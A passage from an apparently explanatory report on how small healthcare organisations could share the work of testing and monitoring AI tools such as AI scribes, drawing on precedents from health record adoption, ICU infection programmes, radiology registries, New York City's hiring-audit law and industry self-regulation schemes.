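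CHAI wants to build on these bodies. In August 2025 it announced a partnership with the National Association of Community Health Centers to survey the centres, write playbooks, train staff and certify suppliers that want to sell to them, Healthcare Dive and Fierce Healthcare reported. State associations and the centres' shared technology networks would serve as hubs. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, has discussed discounts with suppliers. Suppliers also have a reason to take part, because most existing health data come from richer, urban patients and the centres could give them access to data on others. That gives health centres some bargaining power, but using it would mean offering suppliers access to their patients' records.

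The national association is also working with eClinicalWorks, a maker of record systems, to plan an online community for the centres' technology leaders. The company will also offer its AI products through the association, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers*. Members may find it awkward to use the online community to warn one another about a fault in those products.

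### Did hubs work for electronic records?

The case for public money rests largely on the precedent of electronic health records. In 2009 Congress offered doctors payments for adopting them, and in 2010 the government set up regional extension centres to help small and rural practices choose a system, train staff and protect data. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted all or part of an electronic record, compared with 58% of other practices. Gulamali and colleagues conclude that payments alone could not have achieved adoption everywhere and that small practices also needed the centres' help.

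The 31-point gap probably overstates the centres' effect, because practices chose whether to join. Practices that had already decided to buy a record system had more reason to sign up than those whose only doctor planned to keep paper charts until retirement. If 80% of participants would have adopted electronic records anyway, the centres raised adoption among them by nine points. The centres also earned part of their funding when practices reached set milestones, which gave them a reason to recruit practices likely to succeed.

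Telehealth, the other precedent, is even harder to interpret. Government-funded resource centres helped clinics offer remote appointments, and the share of doctors whose practices could offer them rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. But the COVID-19 pandemic began during that period, and Medicare started paying for many more remote appointments.

Neither precedent measured safety. A practice that adopts an AI scribe takes on a new risk, so a hub that raised adoption without improving checks could leave patients worse off. Gulamali and colleagues recognise this and want evaluations to measure safe and effective use. They also expect good support to lead some organisations to drop tools that are not worth having.

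### Help first or duties first?

Gulamali and colleagues argue that governments should pay for help before they impose complicated duties. If a law requires every organisation to validate AI on its own patients, a large teaching hospital can comply, but a rural clinic has neither the analysts nor the data. The clinic then has to do without AI, and its patients miss any benefits. With help, the clinic could validate the AI and use it.

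England's experience supports part of this argument. NHS organisations have had safety standards for years but few safety officers to apply them, and most deployments in the 2025 survey had neither safety report. However, several of the people behind the proposal have an interest in it because they work for organisations that would be hubs, including Duke, DLA Piper, the Mayo Clinic and Epic.

Critics can reply that organisations seek help when they have a duty to meet. The records precedent fits this reply fairly well. Congress had promised the payments before the extension centres existed, and doctors had to show they were using the records before they could get the money. The same law threatened to cut Medicare payments from 2015 for those who did not. Practices therefore went to the centres with a deadline in mind. At North Country, Cortes had trouble persuading managers to join even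 a free programme, because the scribe would cost money. A legal duty to control the AI that clinicians were already using would have strengthened her case.

Duties can also create demand for the wrong help. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at an AI start-up with about ten development staff. The start-up's products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for future requirements, so the possibility of a duty was enough to get staff into the workshop. The staff took seriously the requirements that served users or their own work, and saw those that served mainly to let someone verify compliance as box-ticking. The study covered only one firm, and its participants developed AI rather than deployed it. Still, a clinic that turns to a hub because of an inspection will probably ask for a finished document unless the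 duty itself calls for a test.

A government could fund hubs now and announce a modest duty that starts in three years, such as an annual check of how many planted errors staff catch. The duty would give clinics a reason to ask for help, and the delay would give them time to use it. Some organisations already want help. North Country had to compete for its place in the network, and the US health sector has asked the federal health department for support with implementing, governing and evaluating AI, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). But the tools may arrive before the hubs do. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that a $50 billion federal programme is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve access to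 care or patients' health there.

### Michigan's intensive-care units and England's

Hospital networks for preventing infections provide stronger evidence than any of these programmes, because they counted harm to patients. Many intensive-care patients have a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In the mid-2000s a programme in Michigan aimed to prevent these infections with a few well-known precautions, such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

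The programme gave units support as well as a list. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that 103 units, with 85% of the state's intensive-care beds, completed it. Each formed a team with a senior manager, an infection specialist, a doctor and a nurse. The team leaders had regular conference calls, coaching and two state-wide meetings a year. Every unit had to adopt the same measures but could choose their order and adjust the forms.

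Peter Pronovost, who led the programme, and colleagues reported in 2006 that infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). They had no comparison group, but Jill Marsteller and colleagues later tested a similar programme in a randomised trial of 45 American units. The rate fell from 4.48 to 1.33 in the units that started first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those still waiting to start. The first group began with a higher rate, so some of its larger fall might have happened anyway, but this is still much better evidence than a survey of participants.

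Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat the success with a national programme called Matching Michigan. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied widely in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. The programme probably caused only part of the fall. Units joined in stages, and the programme's own evaluation found that the decline did not speed up after units were trained. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care also fell in parallel.

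For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers visited 19 English units and interviewed 98 people. They found that the programme had little impact in 11 of the 17 units that took part, where the main or only response was a system for collecting infection data. Staff in all 19 units, including the two that had not joined, knew the recommended precautions and widely used them. The researchers did not measure compliance precisely, but their observations suggest that many units changed little because they were already doing most of what the programme asked.

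Michigan's result also owed a lot to relationships between its units. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues argued in a 2011 study, *Explaining Michigan*, that hospitals joined partly because others had, and that staff then felt answerable to their peers for their infection rates. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* describes how their study challenged the popular belief that a "simple checklist" had produced the result. The peer explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it afterwards, with the programme's leaders, for a programme they knew had succeeded. English staff had already been through several government campaigns against infection, and many saw Matching Michigan as another order from the centre.

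An AI network should therefore first find out what its members already do, since a course on reading drafts will add little where doctors already catch nearly every error. Most practices have probably never measured how many errors they catch, so many may have as much room to improve as Michigan's units did. The network also has to agree on what counts as an error before it compares members. If one practice counts every missing detail and another counts only wrong doses, the more careful practice will look more dangerous. For the same reason, England set up a national programme in 2011 to create a standard surveillance system for infections.

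### Paying for help that has to continue

Sharing an expert is fairly cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist costs $150,000 a year and serves 14 health centres, the number in Iowa's association. Each centre would pay about $10,700 a year for about 16 working days of help. Serving all 1,500 centres would take 107 specialists and cost about $16 million a year, or 0.03% of the $50 billion rural programme. The centres would still have to pay for the tools and their own staff's time.

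A clinic loses much of what a hub teaches when its trained staff leave. If a quarter of a clinic's employees leave each year, a clinic that trains one person has a 42% chance of still employing that person after three years. If it trains three, it has an 81% chance of keeping at least one. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net* advises clinics to form a group from existing staff in areas such as IT, compliance and law, since most clinics do not need a separate AI team. That is good advice for a clinic that has such staff, but at North Country the heads of two of those areas had left.

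Hubs also lose people. Mark Sendak, who helped lead the Health AI Partnership and co-wrote the help-first argument, left Duke to run Vega Health, a company that plans to bring AI tools to community and rural hospitals. That may help the hospitals, but they would be getting advice from a seller.

The practice network depended on philanthropy and lasted 12 months. Two of its sites had not started their pilots when it ended, so they had nothing to monitor while their mentors were available. The regional extension centres could be temporary because a practice that has installed its record system and trained its staff has done the hardest part. But a practice has to keep testing an AI scribe, so a hub needs a permanent budget more than a start-up grant.

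State associations are likely to last longer than a special project, since they have members and other work. But the Massachusetts association's AI work is part of a federally funded network, and the centres are short of money. In 2025 their national association estimated that they would lose 35,000 employees and 1,800 sites because of that year's federal tax and spending law, Fierce Healthcare reported. A hub's funder could hold back part of the grant for a visit to each site a year after the help ends. The visitor would repeat the planted-error test and ask who now looks at the results.

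## Can small deployers pool their testing and monitoring?

A planted-error test shows how well a practice's doctors catch an AI scribe's errors. To learn how often the scribe makes errors in ordinary use, someone has to compare real notes with what happened in the consultation, and one practice can rarely check enough notes to find out.

Suppose the practice with nine doctors checks 150 notes and finds three with a serious error, a broader category than the dangerous errors in the earlier examples. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) from about 0.4% to 5.7%. A doctor who writes 25 notes a day would meet a serious error about once a fortnight at the bottom of that range and more than once a day at the top. The partners would want to respond very differently to these two rates, but they can't tell from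 150 notes which is closer to the truth.

If 40 practices each check 150 notes, which is no more work than before, and together find 120 errors among the 6,000, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.4%.

Small sites have few analysts as well as few patients. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 studies from 2010 to April 2025 that met its criteria. Half reported a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation, and none covered generative AI, which AI scribes use. A rural clinic therefore can't make up for having few analysts and patients by looking up how a scribe performed at a similar clinic.

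A real count of scribe errors comes from a much larger organisation, UC Davis Health, a university health system in Sacramento, California. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot there in which 31 doctors rated 356 of the scribe's drafts. Of these drafts, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had invented content. Nineteen (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. Even with 356 drafts, the confidence interval for that figure runs from roughly 3% to 8%.

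The work was light enough for a small practice to repeat. Doctors took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, not counting the time they spent reading the draft. Entering 150 ratings at that speed would take 95 minutes, or about 11 minutes for each of nine doctors.

### How an average can hide one bad practice

Pooling gives a good estimate of the average error rate, but that average may be badly wrong for a particular site. Suppose that 39 of the 40 practices have a true error rate of 2% and the last has a rate of 10%, perhaps because of a poor microphone or an unusual mix of accents. The last practice would average 15 errors in its 150 notes, and each of the others would average three. The pooled rate is 2.2%, which looks normal. If the consortium publishes only that figure, the worst practice will be falsely reassured.

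The simplest protection is a site-level alert, where the consortium contacts any practice whose errors reach a set number. If that number is ten in 150 notes, the practice with the 10% error rate will trigger the alert about 94% of the time. The other 39 practices together will produce a false alarm in only about one of every 28 rounds of checks.

This alert is much worse at finding moderate problems. A practice with a true error rate of 4%, double the norm, would trigger it only 8% of the time. Lowering the threshold to eight errors raises the chance of detection to 25%, but then each round has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. That is acceptable if an alert leads to a friendly phone call, but probably not if it leads to a public warning. After four rounds, or 600 notes, an equally strict alert would find the 4% practice about half the time.

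The consortium also needs an estimate for each practice that doesn't swing wildly with every error. Partial pooling provides one by combining the practice's own result with the group's. In a simple version, the consortium acts as if each practice had already checked another 150 notes and found the usual three errors:

estimated rate = (errors found + 3) / (notes checked + 150)

| Notes checked | Errors found | Practice's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
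|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 150 | 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 150 | 15 | 10% | 6% |

One error in ten notes could easily be bad luck, so the estimate stays close to the group's rate. Fifteen errors in 150 notes are much stronger evidence of a local problem, so the estimate moves much further from it. A practice that found no errors gets an estimate of 1%, which is more realistic than zero.

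The number of extra notes, 150 here, is an assumption about how alike the practices are. The consortium should estimate it from how much its members' results differ, because too large a number can hide the problem again. If the consortium added 1,500 notes and 30 errors, the practice with 15 errors would get an estimate of only 2.7%. Partial pooling also lowers the estimate when a practice has a real problem, so the consortium should base its alerts on the raw counts. A practice with a true error rate of 2% would find 15 or more errors less than once in a million rounds.

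### What the practices have to agree on

Agreeing on what counts as a serious error can be difficult. At UC Davis, each doctor rated severity from 0 to 5. Falsely stating that a patient was taking methadone scored 3, while falsely stating that a patient had diabetes scored 4. Another clinic could reasonably reverse those scores, and Taylor says other institutions would need to calibrate the scale locally. A consortium could ask every member to rate the same 20 invented notes and settle the disagreements before it compares their real results.

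The practices also have to check the same kind of document. Errors in the scribe's drafts reflect the product, the room and the patients, while errors in saved notes also reflect how well doctors review the drafts. Checking both helps the consortium decide what to do after an alert. A practice whose drafts have unusually many errors may need a new microphone, but if only the saved notes are unusually bad, its doctors probably need more time to review drafts.

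Sampling is just as important. The UC Davis team asked doctors who had volunteered for the pilot to rate 20 drafts each, but the median doctor rated 11, despite repeated reminders. If doctors skip the checks on their busiest days, the results will leave out the days when errors are most likely to get through. A computer can pick the notes at random, and the practice can report how many of them nobody checked.

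Another problem is that doctors at UC Davis rated their own consultations, typically about four hours later, without a transcript. A doctor who had forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss would not have noticed that the draft left it out. If patients agree to be recorded, the consortium could compare a few notes with the recordings to get an idea of how many omissions its doctors miss.

Each result needs the scribe's version number and the date, because comparing practices can't reveal a fault that affects them all at once. If an update raised the error rate everywhere from 2% to 3%, every practice would still look average. The expected number of errors at a single practice would rise from 3 to 4.5, which nobody would notice. Across 40 practices it would rise from 120 to 180, far more than chance would explain, but the consortium could connect the rise with the update only if it knew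 when each practice received the update.

Patient privacy need not prevent practices from pooling their testing and monitoring, since they can share counts without sharing notes. They still have to be careful when breaking those counts down by patient group. If a practice has two patients who speak Tigrinya, a published error rate for Tigrinya speakers may reveal something about both of them.

Finally, somebody has to be paid to check the results and phone the practices. Otherwise, forty practices could fill in a shared spreadsheet for a year without anyone noticing the one with the 10% rate.

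### Minutes saved and errors missed

OCHIN runs a shared version of Epic's record system for community health centres and other clinics, so it can collect data that no single clinic could. Epic's Signal dashboard shows how long clinicians spend on notes and how much they write after hours. OCHIN (2026) reports that in November 2025, time spent on notes had fallen by 14%, or about eight minutes a day, and after-hours charting by 6%, among clinics evaluating a scribe called Abridge. An evaluation a month earlier estimated a return of $5 to $5.50 for every dollar spent on Abridge and another scribe, DAX Copilot.

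These results can help a clinic decide whether it can afford a scribe, and they show that pooling is feasible on a shared record system, but they don't include an error rate. Liam Thornton, who works on clinician efficiency at OCHIN, calls the dashboard "only one piece of the puzzle" and recommends combining it with feedback from clinicians.

Time savings can also rise as safety falls. A doctor who stops reading the drafts will save more time than one who reads them carefully, so the most careless clinic in a network could look best on the dashboard. At Signature Health, an OCHIN member in Ohio, AI scribes were drafting 15% of notes (6,942 of 45,565) by January 2026. If the UC Davis rate applied there, about 370 of those drafts would have contained a serious error, and a record of minutes saved would not show how many of them clinicians corrected.

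Research on scribes also tends to focus on time. A study of more than 1,800 users at five American sites found that scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to HIT Consultant (2026). A randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, compared two scribes with usual care. Its main outcome was the time doctors spent writing notes, and it assessed safety and accuracy with survey questions. Doctors in the trial used the scribes in about 15,000 visits. Checking the notes from a tenth of those visits would have measured the rate of serious errors to within about one percentage point.

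*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examines six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Five measured efficiency systematically, but none made a structured comparison of the AI's notes with notes written by people. One reviewer chose the six as illustrative examples, and organisations may have done such checks without publishing them. Still, a small clinic that searches the literature will find it much easier to learn how much time a scribe saves than how often it records false information, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have.

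The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans, gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians the same recordings of standardised patient visits. According to RT Magazine, the AI notes scored lower than the clinicians' notes in all ten areas of quality, including accuracy. Thousands of clinics can share the results of one such test, but it doesn't measure how well the products work in each clinic's own rooms and with its own patients.

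Suppliers' data on how much doctors edit drafts could be a cheap addition to error checks. At UC Davis, doctors left 14.9% of 960 sampled drafts unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Neither extreme proves that a doctor was careless or careful. But if a practice's share of unedited drafts doubled within a few months, somebody should find out whether the scribe had improved or the doctors had stopped reading.

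### A registry that compares AI with radiologists

Radiology has gone further towards continuous monitoring. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs Assess-AI, a registry to which hospitals and imaging centres send data on the AI tools they use. The college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks.

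A site sends the registry the AI's result, the radiologist's report, details of the scan and some facts about the patient. A language model identifies findings in the report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agreed, and compares that figure with a national benchmark and with similar sites. It also records the software version and the imaging equipment. Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* explains that departments change their scanners and protocols over time, which can change how well an AI tool works.

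Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can mislead. If the AI and the radiologist both miss the same bleed, the registry counts an agreement. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may also be more likely to accept it, which would raise the agreement rate without making either of them more accurate. The language model can also misread a report. The American College of Radiology acknowledges this in its *Assess-AI FAQs* and calls the model's reading a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

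Disagreements are therefore the most useful output. The college provides software that lets a site examine these cases locally, and someone there can look at the scan again and decide whether the AI or the radiologist was right. In its guidance, the college also tells sites to test each tool before using it and to define "stop rules", the conditions under which they would switch it off. However, cases that both the AI and the radiologist got wrong will not trigger an alert. To find those, a site would need a second radiologist to reread a random sample of scans on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed.

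The registry is affordable for small sites. Fees range from $1,500 for sites with the fewest radiologists and imaging locations to $12,500 for the largest, and sites new to the college's registries pay another $500. The scan date is the only protected health information a site must send, but the site is responsible for removing everything else that could identify the patient.

The college's announcement describes how the registry works but gives no performance results, such as how many faults the registry has found or whether any site has switched off a tool because of it. Those results would be better evidence of the registry's value than the number of sites enrolled.

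Community clinics may eventually get help from "assurance resource providers", companies that CHAI vets to do jobs such as monitoring and maintaining AI tools. Fierce Healthcare reported that CHAI, under its partnership with the health centres' national association, wants these providers to validate the AI models that clinics use, and wants the centres' own technology networks and state associations to join them. This makes technical sense because many health centres already share a record system, so a provider could collect the same data from all of them.

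This is still a plan and has not produced any error rates. A clinic considering one of these providers should ask whether it will receive its own results as well as the network's average, and who will call if the two differ. It should also ask whether the provider will count errors or mainly report on use and time saved.

### Borrowed audits in New York

New York City has rules on when an organisation may rely on evidence from others. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

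The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city does not require a particular ratio, or any action if the result is poor, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

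A small firm with 30 applicants a year can't calculate meaningful ratios, so New York City lets employers pool data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if the employer gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements.

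The first condition is sensible, but the city doesn't set a minimum for how much data an employer must contribute, require separate results for each employer, or require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Federal guidelines on selection tests are stricter. They let an employer borrow another's validity study only if the workers in it "perform substantially the same major work behaviors", according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*.

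The pooled audit can then hide a bad site, just as the pooled error rate did. Suppose 40 employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At 39 of them, the tool selects 50 men and 45 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. The last employer uses a higher cut-off score or hires for a different job, and there the tool selects 50 men and 25 women, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled ratio is 0.89, and the last employer can lawfully publish it. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group that is common among one employer's applicants could disappear from the pooled results.

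Early research found few published audits. In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. They called this situation "null compliance". In the 13 distinct reports they collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

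Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for more audit reports, and by November 2024 had found 44, containing 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used real data and 16% used test data. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

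Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools supplied by HireVue, and the audits seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rules may well permit this, but a job applicant reading Pfizer's audit could not learn how the tool had treated applicants at Pfizer.

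The results were also less reassuring than in the earlier study. Just over half of the 116 audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and the figure dropped to 28% when the missing applicants were assumed to resemble the rest. Audits were also difficult to compare from year to year, because they often did not identify the tool's version and some employers had overwritten the old report with the new one. The researchers, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommend that future laws of this kind require the regulator to keep every audit in one public collection.

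They knew of no enforcement action under New York City's AI hiring law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller partly explains why. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

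The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could reveal a cut-off score that a pooled audit had hidden. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of tough enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. City inspectors need such lists too, because the published audits leave out tools that employers decided the law did not cover.

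## Who keeps a consortium honest, and who answers when shared assurance fails?

An employer in New York City can comply with the law by publishing a pooled bias audit, even if its own use of the hiring tool is the worst in the pool. Members of any consortium face a similar temptation to neglect their own safety work, because patients, customers and inspectors can see the consortium's badge but not what each member does.

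Suppose membership is worth £3,000 a year to a medical practice and the local safety work costs £4,000, as in the earlier example. If nobody checks, the practice does best financially by joining and skipping the work. If the consortium visits one member in 20 each year and expels those that have done nothing, a practice that skips the work saves £4,000 and loses an average of £150 from the risk of expulsion. The work would pay for itself only if expulsion cost the practice at least £80,000, or £8,000 if the consortium visited every member every other year. Most doctors also want to avoid harming patients, so these figures exaggerate the temptation, but even a good practice with no spare time has the same financial incentive to skip the work.

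A supplier that funds the consortium or helps write its standards gains if those standards measure what its product does well. The supplier of an AI scribe, for example, would benefit from a standard that measures minutes saved.

### The chemical industry's badge

The American chemical industry provides the most thorough test of this problem. Its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, in October 1989. By then, the Bhopal disaster in India had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s.

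Every member of the association had to adopt the codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code called for continuing reductions in waste but specified no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress each year. The association expelled nobody for falling short, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

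In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tracked the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from being seen as members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly.

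The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry in the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

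Later researchers had longer records and tried harder to account for the kinds of firm that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were nearly four years behind similar non-members.

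The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 15% on the same baseline. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Firms may have used the programme's advice where it saved them money.

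The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to other firms after the programme began. Membership was therefore valuable whether or not a firm had improved its practices. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members by changing public perceptions of the industry rather than its conduct.

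Outside auditing, an obvious remedy, had disappointing results in Responsible Care, which made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. However, King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

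These studies do not rule out a small benefit. But the auditors certified each firm's management system, much as the Joint Commission's certificate covers a hospital's arrangements for AI. A firm can have an orderly system for managing pollution without polluting less. The trade association now reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). It gives no figure for non-members, which readers would need to judge the programme.

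### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

American nuclear operators have a much stricter association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in its part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

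An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, compares it with standards that go beyond the law, and gives it an overall numerical score. INPO then checks that the plant has corrected the problems the team found. The industry expected to lend about 650 people in 2025 for short assignments such as these visits, so the evaluators include people who do the same work elsewhere. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member.

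Suspension matters because other bodies act on INPO's judgements. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO sends its evaluation reports to the operators' mutual insurer, which considers them when setting premiums. INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

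Operators also have a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because one serious accident could turn the public against all of them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors help pay for it through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

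As with small airlines, accidents are too rare to show how much INPO has improved safety, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Unexpected shutdowns are common enough to count, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer of them.

Both layers of oversight have also failed together. In 2002 staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. The plant's owner belonged to INPO, and the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown to inspect the vessel. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that problems in the NRC's own programmes had contributed to the failure and persisted.

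It is unclear whether newcomers will accept such intrusive visits from INPO. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections of its own, and its chair cites the industry's strong safety culture to justify many of its changes. If members follow a voluntary body's rules because they fear the regulator, a regulator that eases its oversight because the body is working may weaken it.

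AI deployers lack much of what makes INPO work. If one clinic's AI scribe records a wrong dose, other clinics don't get closed. INPO also costs about $110 million a year, or more than $1 million per reactor, which is far more than small practices could afford. Staff lending is easier to copy. If each of 100 practices lent one doctor for two days a year, the consortium could send two visitors to every practice for one day a year.

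### Farmers who inspect one another

Group certification creates a shared risk for very small producers. A coffee farmer with two hectares cannot afford an organic inspector's visit, so several hundred farmers form a group that shares one certificate. The group appoints internal inspectors, who visit every farm each year. An outside certifier checks the group's records and reinspects a sample of farms. The Research Institute of Organic Agriculture (FiBL) in Switzerland estimated in 2019 that about 2.6 million farmers worldwide belonged to such groups.

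European Union law allows a group up to 2,000 members and requires the certifier to re-inspect at least 5% of them, and no fewer than ten, each year. If the group's internal inspectors miss violations or fail to deal with them, and this puts the products' organic status in doubt, the certifier must withdraw the whole group's certificate. A careful farmer can therefore lose the organic price because of a neighbour's violations, and so has a reason to want a strict inspector.

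The same rule can also discourage reporting. An internal inspector often lives in the village or works for the cooperative that buys the crop. Reporting a friend who sprayed a banned pesticide may cost that friend a year's income, and if the inspector says nothing, the certifier probably won't visit that farm.

Few published figures show how many violations internal inspectors catch, so the system's wide use is not evidence that it works well. Certifiers could estimate a catch rate from their repeat visits. If a certifier re-inspects 20 farms and finds 24 serious violations, 18 of which the internal inspectors had already recorded, the internal inspectors' estimated catch rate is 18/24, or 75%. The certifier does not need to find every violation, but the two inspections must be independent. In practice both inspectors will tend to notice the obvious violations and miss the hidden ones, so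 the true rate is probably lower than the estimate.

A consortium of medical practices could adopt the whole arrangement. Its own visitors would go to every practice, and an outsider would repeat some of the visits and publish the share of problems the consortium's visitors had caught. The consortium should also follow the European rule's emphasis by putting the group's certificate at risk when its visitors overlook or hide a problem, but not when a practice reports one. If every reported error threatened the certificate, members would soon stop reporting them.

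### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from government inspections. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect, which avoids the usual problem of inspectors going where they expect trouble. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

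Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%). The cost of injuries fell 26% (interval 8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers did not have the lists from which the regulator had drawn its random sample. They instead chose comparison firms matched by industry, region and other features. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate" in its review of the study. It also noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable. The firms had at least ten employees, so the study cannot show what a visit would do for a therapist who works alone.

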